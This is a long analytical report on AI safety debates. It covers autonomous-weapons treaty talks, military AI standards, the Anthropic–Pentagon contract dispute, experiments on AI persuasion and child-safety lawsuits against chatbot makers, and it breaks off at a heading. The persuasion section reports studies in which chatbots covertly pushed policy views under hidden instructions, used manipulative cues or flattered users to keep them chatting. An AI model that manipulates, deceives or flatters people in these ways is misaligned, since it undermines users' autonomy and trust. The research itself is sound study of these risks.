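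A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without an agreement to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the negotiations. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument. States will decide after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

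The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted. The Swiss view has some merit because the experts can now move from a list of elements to a text. But the question that divided the conference is still open. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, but the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so their support alone will not be enough.

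Russia argues that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. A defender of the existing law can say that its limits apply to every weapon, whether or not a computer aims it. But applying those limits requires someone to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The ICRC warns that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will hit. That makes it hard for the user to judge whether a particular attack is lawful.

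Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of what armies do with AI. For example, software that recommends a hundred targets a day to an officer who approves them all is not an autonomous weapon under the UN's or the ICRC's definition.

### How safe is safe enough in war?

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, are more concerned with military systems that don't work. They extend the safety engineers' complaint about borrowed terms, and argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations lower the standards for military systems by changing what those terms mean. They call this "safety revisionism".

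Chauncey Starr was an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped invent quantitative risk analysis. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that experts should estimate how many people a technology would kill, but that in a democracy they should not decide whether that number was acceptable. He regarded experts making such decisions as a sign of autocracy.

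Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI. According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with limits of their own choosing, and have justified them by a race with China and by speculative threats to humanity's existence. A safety case should show that a system meets a target already set, but Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set the target. They also criticise companies that claim a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" but state no probability or number of deaths. Established industries, by contrast, use four standard levels with numerical limits. At the strictest, a protective function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the weakest, once in ten.

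They also object to general tests. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no certificate covers vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on a set of puzzles doesn't show that a model can choose targets.

Their main examples come from Gaza. Citing press reports, they say that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, although such models were known to be less accurate in Arabic than in English. Israeli forces also estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, a method that missed people whose phones were off and children without phones.

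Errors also accumulate when one system feeds another. If transcription, translation, identification and location are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time, so nearly one recommendation in five will contain a mistake. Even the weakest of the four standard levels allows only one failure in ten, but those levels apply to protective functions such as emergency shutdown, so the comparison is only rough.

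This is good evidence that armies have used AI without enough testing, but there is much less evidence that safety vocabulary was to blame. Khlaaf and West say that borrowed terms can mislead the officials who approve military systems, but they don't identify an official who was misled or show that Israeli forces relied on any company's safety framework. Their closest example is Task Force Lima, a group the US Department of Defense created to work out how to evaluate such models. It tested general capabilities and didn't start from established military practice, and the department followed it with a unit for "rapid" experimentation.

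Khlaaf and West are more convincing about politics. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that building things such as reliable power plants, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the AI future. Khlaaf and West reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. Vance could contrast safety with reliable power plants because "safety" had come to suggest something other than engineering.

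Khlaaf and West want elected bodies and the public to set the limits, and armed forces to keep their existing standards. Lower military standards could also spread to civilian life, since each sector borrows from the other. In 2023, Khlaaf recommended MIL-STD-882 as a basis for assessing AI in general. Her example hazard was a language model whose biased text harms some groups more than others, and she rated its severity "critical" and its likelihood "occasional". She clearly doesn't think an engineering approach has to exclude social harms.

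### The case for military adoption

Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay is dangerous too, because American soldiers and allied civilians could die if China's armed forces gain an advantage from AI while their own side waits for better tests. Some supporters also say that AI will reduce civilian casualties. Khlaaf and West describe these arguments but reject them. They think untested systems would weaken the United States, because adversaries could tamper with the commercial data and models the systems depend on. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

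Models have improved a great deal since Khlaaf and West wrote in 2025, so the error rates behind their examples may be out of date. Their demand for tests under realistic conditions still applies, because an army can't know how much a model has improved at a military task until somebody tests it on that task.

Their rejection of human performance as a standard for judging AI is harder to defend. They say that AI fails differently and less predictably than people do, and that people have used flattering comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable self-driving cars. But human analysts already choose targets and make mistakes. If a system were wrong half as often, an army that refused to use it would be responsible for deaths it could have prevented.

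Comparing error rates can mislead, because software also changes how often an army attacks. If analysts approve 100 strikes a month and 10% hit the wrong target, that is 10 wrong strikes. If software halves the error rate to 5% but allows 400 strikes a month, 20 will hit the wrong target. Different analysts also tend to make different mistakes, whereas a flawed model may repeat the same mistake wherever an army uses it.

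### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over who may set limits on military AI. ASIS International's *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic* says the company signed a contract with the department in 2024 and renewed it in 2025 with two main conditions: the department could not use its technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans at home. Other military work was allowed. According to Built In, tensions grew after news that the Pentagon had used Claude during the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

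In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk" in the department's systems. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Amodei said the label applied only to work done directly under the department's contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

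According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*, Anthropic justified its limit on autonomous weapons by saying that current models weren't reliable enough, and its limit on domestic surveillance by saying that such surveillance would violate people's rights. The reliability argument, which a safety engineer would recognise, will weaken if models improve, but the rights argument won't, since a more accurate surveillance system would intrude on people more effectively. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, rejected any limits imposed by a private contractor.

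Starr's principle gives the department some support. A company estimates risk when it reports how often its model misidentifies targets, but when it forbids the use, it also decides how much risk is acceptable. But a memorandum from Hegseth is hardly the public deliberation that Khlaaf and West have in mind, and a company isn't obliged to sell its product for a use just because that use is legal.

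The dispute doesn't fit neatly with Khlaaf and West's account of the industry either. The arguments for an arms race that they criticise include a newspaper article that Amodei co-wrote in January 2025. A year later he cited the unreliability of AI as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, and his company lost a major customer as a result. But Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work before the dispute, and Khlaaf and West would object to much of what it continued to allow.

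The supply-chain label also shifted the argument from safety to security. Anthropic was worried about what the department might do to other people with Claude, and the department responded that Claude was a danger to the department itself.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one in March and ruled against it in August. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. She found evidence of retaliation in the record, but none that Anthropic could sabotage its model.

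The company lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

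Even a complete victory in court would not have made the Pentagon a customer again. MeriTalk notes that Lin's ruling didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and an official had said in June that the move to other systems was about two-thirds complete. As reported, the rulings dealt with retaliation and the government's powers over its suppliers, and did not decide whether any current model is reliable enough to fire a weapon without a person's approval.

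## Persuasion and manipulation

A chatbot may change someone's mind without doing any visible harm. Whether its influence is a safety problem depends on how it changed the person's mind and what happened as a result. Most experiments measure how far people's opinions moved, but not the method of persuasion or its consequences.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. A car dealer who truthfully tells a customer that a car has had one owner is persuading her. If he rushes her into signing before she has read the contract, he is manipulating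 her, and if he invents a rival buyer to rush her, he is also deceiving her.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* is the wrong of undermining someone's ability to decide for herself, and they hold that every manipulation causes it, even one that fails. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the manipulation works and leaves her worse off. If the dealer's customer ends up with an excellent car, she has suffered process harm but no outcome harm.

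People in the same company can define harmful manipulation differently. King (2026) announced this research for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, and described harmful manipulation as tricking people into making harmful choices. If a chatbot used invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting, Akbulut and colleagues would count that as harmful manipulation, but King's wording probably wouldn't cover it, because quitting is good for the smoker.

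### Three chatbots

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a proposed tax. The chatbot tells her it will argue for the tax and gives her several true arguments, and she changes her mind. Akbulut and colleagues call this rational persuasion because the goal is transparent, the evidence is relevant, and she has time to think. True arguments can still mislead if the chatbot leaves out the best objection, but human campaigners do that too, and a voter who knows she is hearing one side can allow for it.

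Suppose the company behind the chatbot has secretly instructed it to insert the same true arguments into conversations about household budgets. The voter can still check every argument, so the chatbot hasn't bypassed her reasoning about the tax. But she thinks she is getting neutral help, so she has no reason to look for the other side. This fails the requirement of a transparent goal. It also seems deceptive about the source of the arguments, though not about the tax.

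In a cruder case in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, which is one reason to think that a company deliberately using its chatbot to push a view would be more subtle.

A third chatbot tells a user that his mediocre novel is brilliant so that he will keep chatting. It may not aim to influence his other opinions. The praise is deceptive and exploits his wish for approval. Whether it harms him depends on what follows, since he might enjoy a pleasant evening or quit his job to write. Fearnley and Habli describe a similar mechanism in social media, where recommendation algorithms exploit people's biases and emotional sensitivities to hold their attention and can add to anxiety and isolation.

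Flattery is hard to write a rule against because encouragement is often sincere and useful. Tests can also easily miss it. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. Flattery isn't one of them, so a chatbot that only flattered users could get a perfect score. DarkBench, another test they mention, does cover flattery, as well as tactics for keeping users.

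### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison between AI and skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

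The researchers set up the study so that the humans could perform at their best. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
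| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

As coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

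AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to human length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of conversations the researchers compared, those with more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. Thirteen averages can't prove that the claims caused the change, but the AI did lose its advantage when it was limited to fewer claims.

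Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. This weakens the assumption that people who have time to think will reject bad evidence. A chatbot could seem rational, use no emotional pressure, and still mislead people with a long list of claims, some of them false.

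The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with an AI system or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinion, and they detected no effect on a new donation.

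The experimental setting also favoured AI. Everyone communicated by text, the persuaders were strangers, and participants were paid to take part. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so even the persuaders who used only honest arguments were concealing which they were.

Results also vary with the subject and the country. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises a 2025 American study in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that across experiments in four countries, chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more.

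### Eight weeks of covert argument

These studies show what happens once a persuasive conversation has begun. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps: people must *receive* a message and then *accept* it. If an argument convinces 20 of every 100 people who hear it, but only three in every 100 people hear it, it persuades fewer than one person in 100. In a survey experiment, everyone receives the message, so the experiment measures only acceptance.

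Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

- One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
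- A control group used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers measured the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers differ. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the open conversation would move someone from the middle to ahead of 64% of people, and the covert campaign would move her ahead of 51%.

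They also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary referendum. The covert campaign shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point shift can't be distinguished from zero, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The result on the full three-question scale is only slightly more certain.

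The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was also small, at 0.068 standard deviations. These people saw much less argument than those in the open conversation. The relevant passages had a median length of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

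The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert arguments were days or weeks old. If the 21 points faded as quickly as AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, only about three would remain after several months. But timing doesn't explain most of the gap. Even among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was less than a third as large as the open one.

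The experiment also doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion fail. In a smaller test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the effect remained three weeks later. A hidden instruction can work quite well when people are already discussing the subject at length, so it may be a bigger danger for someone who asks a chatbot how to vote than for someone who asks about sinus treatments. Requests for advice on how to vote are rare so far, at about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

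### A large effect is not yet manipulation

Good arguments, false ones or pressure can all produce a change of 13 or 21 points, so neither figure measures manipulation. The figures don't measure harm either. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is more than their own open conversation achieved, and most people would call it a benefit. An AI system that talks someone into giving 21 pence to a children's charity has also been very persuasive without obviously harming anyone.

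Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure the process and the effect separately. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. For one group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative cues. For another, they gave it the hidden goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

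In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but the researchers found no significant difference between their effects. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but not at reversing them. On supplements, it was better at reversing them. Manipulation therefore sometimes adds to a model's influence, but a tester can't infer how influential a model is from how often it manipulates, or the reverse.

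The outcomes in these studies were deliberately mild, since it would be unethical to trick people into ruinous investments. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants risked only small bonuses. The results can't show how often AI manipulation seriously harms people outside a laboratory.

Manipulation can be harmful even when its effect is small. A failed attempt still involves process harm, which is harm from the manipulative process itself, and Velez and colleagues point out that even a very small shift could matter in a close election.

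### Persuasion in company frameworks

OpenAI's first framework for dangerous capabilities, from 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion. It covers a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

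OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but not which ones it failed. The experiments show that persuasion can be measured. It most likely failed on severity, because a swayed election might lead to a war or an economic crisis only after many further decisions by other people. It may also have failed the last criterion, since opinions change slowly and opponents can answer back. Whether it counts as new depends on the comparison. Propaganda is very old, but no earlier persuader was tireless, outperformed world champions and cost almost nothing.

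OpenAI argued that many of the risks of persuasion and manipulation need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would address them by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse, and applying its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It also supported state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

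Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but objected that this did not excuse the company from tracking it. He noted that OpenAI had even dropped persuasion from its list of subjects for further research. His objection has some force, because society can also prepare for cyberattacks, and OpenAI still tracks those.

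Google moved in the opposite direction five months later, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which the company has to consider extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had developed new tests for it. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but labels it "exploratory" because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale.

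Google also says that harm from manipulation would arrive relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so it concludes that very costly security for such models isn't justified. Slow, correctable harm would not meet OpenAI's fifth criterion. The two companies may therefore largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether a framework for severe risks should include one that society has time to respond to.

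Google's threshold covers misuse, which its framework describes as harm by "threat actors" who use a model. It doesn't cover a company that secretly instructs its own chatbot to promote a policy, or one that lets its chatbot flatter people to keep them online. Few other companies' frameworks mention manipulation. The British government's AI Security Institute does study it, and supported Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

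### The European ban and code of practice

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The Act's preamble objects to how such techniques influence people, saying that they impair autonomy and free choice. But the ban also depends on the outcome, because it applies only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm".

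The final version of Article 5 covers psychological harm only if it is significant. Fearnley and Habli cite the article as evidence that safety now extends to milder psychological harm, but the wording they quote, "physical or psychological harm", comes from an earlier draft.

A chatbot that openly gives a voter true arguments is clearly outside the ban. The covert version might count as using a deceptive technique, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that one changed opinion about a tax is a significant harm. The flattering chatbot probably wouldn't fall under the ban if it only wasted a user's evenings, but it could if, for example, it led a depressed user to stop taking his medication.

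The EU's voluntary code of practice deals with models before any harm has happened. When developers assess harmful manipulation under the code, they must pay particular attention to the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations and important decision-makers, partly because this could undermine democratic processes.

Akbulut and colleagues read both European texts as defining manipulation mainly by its outcomes, and argue that developers should test for process harm as well. Before release, a developer can observe what a model writes but not how it will affect millions of users. Small harms to individuals may also add up to a large harm to society. This is a good argument for testing more widely than the law bans, but a weaker one for banning more, because 8.8% of the replies contained a manipulative cue even when the model had no instructions to use any.

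### Tests, labels and laws

Developers can use capability tests to measure how persuasive a model can be before anyone uses it. The tests are less useful for telling good influence from bad, because a model that explains a subject clearly will usually be good at arguing about it. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down, participants also felt that they learned less from it. Results may not transfer between countries, because participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most of Akbulut and colleagues' measures. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive messages reach people in ordinary use. They also want independent auditors to repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions to detect any sudden political slant.

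An audit of this kind is particularly well suited to the covert chatbot, because the hidden instruction has to affect what the chatbot writes. The audit would be less effective if the company gave different users different instructions. Velez and colleagues hope that market pressure will also help, because people in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But those differences were small, and the group used the chatbot about as much as the other participants did, though the researchers were paying them to use it.

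Disclosure is easier but may not reduce persuasion much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label is still useful if the aim is to respect people's choices, because it tells them whom they are dealing with. Everybody knows the covert chatbot is a machine, so the useful information is that somebody has told it to promote a policy. Disclosure does even less about flattery, because people can enjoy it while knowing where it comes from.

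Election law can require campaigns to disclose who paid for a message, and it could treat a chatbot that a campaign uses to text voters much like a paid canvasser. But it usually covers candidates, parties and ballot measures, often during a fixed period. It might not apply at all to an eight-week effort to change opinions about basic income when no vote is approaching.

Consumer protection law fits the flattering chatbot better because it commonly forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and a regulator doesn't have to prove a catastrophe or a threat to democracy. A company that advertised neutral advice while secretly promoting a cause might also be liable for misleading its customers. A case about flattery would be hard to prove, because the regulator would need evidence that the company designed or knowingly kept the flattery to hold users' attention, and would have to distinguish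 it from ordinary politeness.

All of these laws face a free speech objection. Politics normally involves trying to change people's minds, and a government that could ban arguments for being too persuasive would be tempted to use that power against its opponents. People also have an interest in hearing arguments, whether a person or an AI produces them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap, effective persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, so strict limits might protect those who already have influence.

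The objection is very strong against any general limit on persuasiveness, including one that would stop a chatbot from openly giving a voter true arguments. It is weaker against rules on fraud or hidden sponsorship, because everyone can still make the same arguments openly. Even those rules need care, because an official who decides which claims are deceptive can favour one side. Requiring a company to disclose the instructions it gives a chatbot carries less of this risk than letting a regulator judge whether the chatbot's opinions are balanced.

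Leaving companies to regulate political persuasion by AI doesn't remove the risk of manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the firms that build the most persuasive systems could favor one side in political contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for. OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning prevent some manipulation, but they also stop small campaigns from using its tools to make honest arguments, and voters have no say in the restrictions.

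## Suitability for children

"Child safety" in AI can mean at least four things: keeping unsuitable content away from children, preventing harmful relationships with chatbots, stopping sexual exploitation, or protecting children's learning and development. Some of these problems are product defects, some are crimes, and some are matters of taste or upbringing that sensible parents disagree about.

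### Four problems with one name

The law usually keeps pornography from minors, but most other unsuitable content is a matter of taste or upbringing. One family may let a 12-year-old read horror stories while another doesn't, without either being wrong about safety. But content can become a legal matter when a company makes promises about it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states suing OpenAI accuse it of putting up a façade of safety, partly through the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

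Companion chatbots, AI systems that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, can harm a child without producing any shocking content. A lonely teenager may come to rely on one and see less of his friends, and the chatbot may agree when he writes that life isn't worth living. This is the best candidate for a product defect, because the company decides whether its chatbot stores past conversations, imitates affection or cuts off a dangerous exchange.

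Offenders may use AI to exploit children sexually, for example by having a chatbot write messages that win a child's trust or an image generator turn a school photograph into a sexual picture. British law treats realistic computer-made pictures of this kind much like indecent photographs of children. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common or severe it is. A generator that produces sexual pictures of children on request is defective, so the offender's guilt doesn't excuse the company that made it.

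Effects on learning are the hardest to classify. A pupil who has a chatbot write all her essays may never learn to write, but parents and schools disagree about how much help is too much, as they once did about calculators. The states' complaints against OpenAI include harm to critical thinking. California laws leave part of the decision to families by letting them opt out of school laptops (Associated Press, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026). A chatbot sold as a tutor might still be defective if it only supplied answers, because it wouldn't do what the buyer paid for.

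### What the lawsuits have established

Character.AI is an app that lets people talk to AI characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a character inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to an AFP report in Dawn. The developers argued that the American constitution's protection of free speech covered their chatbots. Payne (2025) reports in *In lawsuit over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments* that a federal judge, Anne Conway, rejected that argument "at least for now" in May 2025 and let the case continue.

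At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. The ruling therefore didn't establish that a chatbot had caused a death. Legal Reader reports that Conway also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, so the free speech question remained open.

In January 2026, before a jury heard Garcia's suit, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it, along with other families' suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement doesn't decide who was right, so these cases show little more than that the two companies preferred not to go to trial.

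The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His family alleges in their complaint that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". They also allege that OpenAI used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

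Both sides could be right about what the chat history contains, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and make things worse in the next. The history can't show what Raine would have done without ChatGPT, so it can't settle the question of cause.

His family is relying partly on strict product liability, which requires them to prove that OpenAI's product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. In California, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The comparison with copyright helps the family on the second test because it suggests that a safer design was available and affordable.

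In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Some of these cases concern adults. Fortune (2025) reported that six of seven suits filed on one day in November 2025 were on behalf of adults and the seventh was on behalf of a 17-year-old. A single San Francisco court now manages trial preparation, but each family still has to prove its own case.

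A suit from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify the defect. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, alleges that ChatGPT steered him into philosophical discussions he hadn't asked for, and that these persuaded him that living meant suffering and that dying would set him free. It says he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", Greek for a flourishing life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

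A word count shows the topics of the conversations but not their effect on him. One of the family's lawyers also complains that the discussions were far beyond the boy's age and maturity. This objection to the content is fairly weak, because 15-year-olds read bleak philosophy and poetry at school. The allegation about the relationship is stronger. A teacher who discussed the same ideas could notice that a pupil was taking them to heart and ring his parents.

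The eight states instead mainly charge that OpenAI described its products as safe, especially to parents, when they weren't. In a case about misleading claims, a state generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Bernard and Hendrix list what the complaints count as unsafe: encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. This list is very close to the broad definition of AI safety. The lawyers had a practical reason to adopt that definition, because the more harms "safe" rules out, the easier it is to show that OpenAI's claim was false.

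### Evidence from outside the courts

Even if every family won in court, the verdicts wouldn't show how often chatbots harm teenagers. If ten million teenagers used chatbots and chatbots had no effect on suicide, an annual suicide rate of five per 100,000 would still mean about 500 deaths a year among them, and some of those teenagers would leave behind chatbot conversations about their despair. Engineers could still learn from these conversations, because the logs record exactly how a system responded to someone in danger, and one bad response is enough to reveal a fault.

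Researchers can look for such faults without waiting for a death. They open an account for an imaginary 13-year-old, send a fixed set of messages, and grade the replies. If 30 of 100 replies about self-harm contain dangerous instructions, the safeguards don't work reliably for a user of that stated age. This method can test claims such as the states' complaint that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to get round, and anyone can repeat the test on the next model. But the test doesn't show how often real 13-year-olds send such messages or what they do afterwards. A short script can also miss a fault that appears only after months of conversation.

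Research by Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, found that seven in ten teenagers had used companion chatbots (CalMatters (2026)). Use is so common that the question matters even if dependence is rare. If only one user in 50 were dependent, that would still be about 14 in every 1,000 teenagers. But the survey figure doesn't show how many are dependent, because it combines teenagers who tried a chatbot as a joke with those who talk to one every night.

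Researchers have to follow the same children over time to find out whether chatbots make them lonelier. If heavy users are lonelier than their classmates, chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely children may have turned to chatbots for company. Measuring loneliness before the children start using chatbots, and again a year later, helps to separate these explanations. A randomised experiment would separate them better. Velez and colleagues could assign adults to different chatbots for eight weeks, but an ethics board would be unlikely to let anyone assign children to a companion that might harm them. It might allow a trial of an extra safeguard. Nobody can yet know the effects of growing up with these systems, because a child who was ten when ChatGPT came out is now only about 14.

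### California's companion-chatbot law

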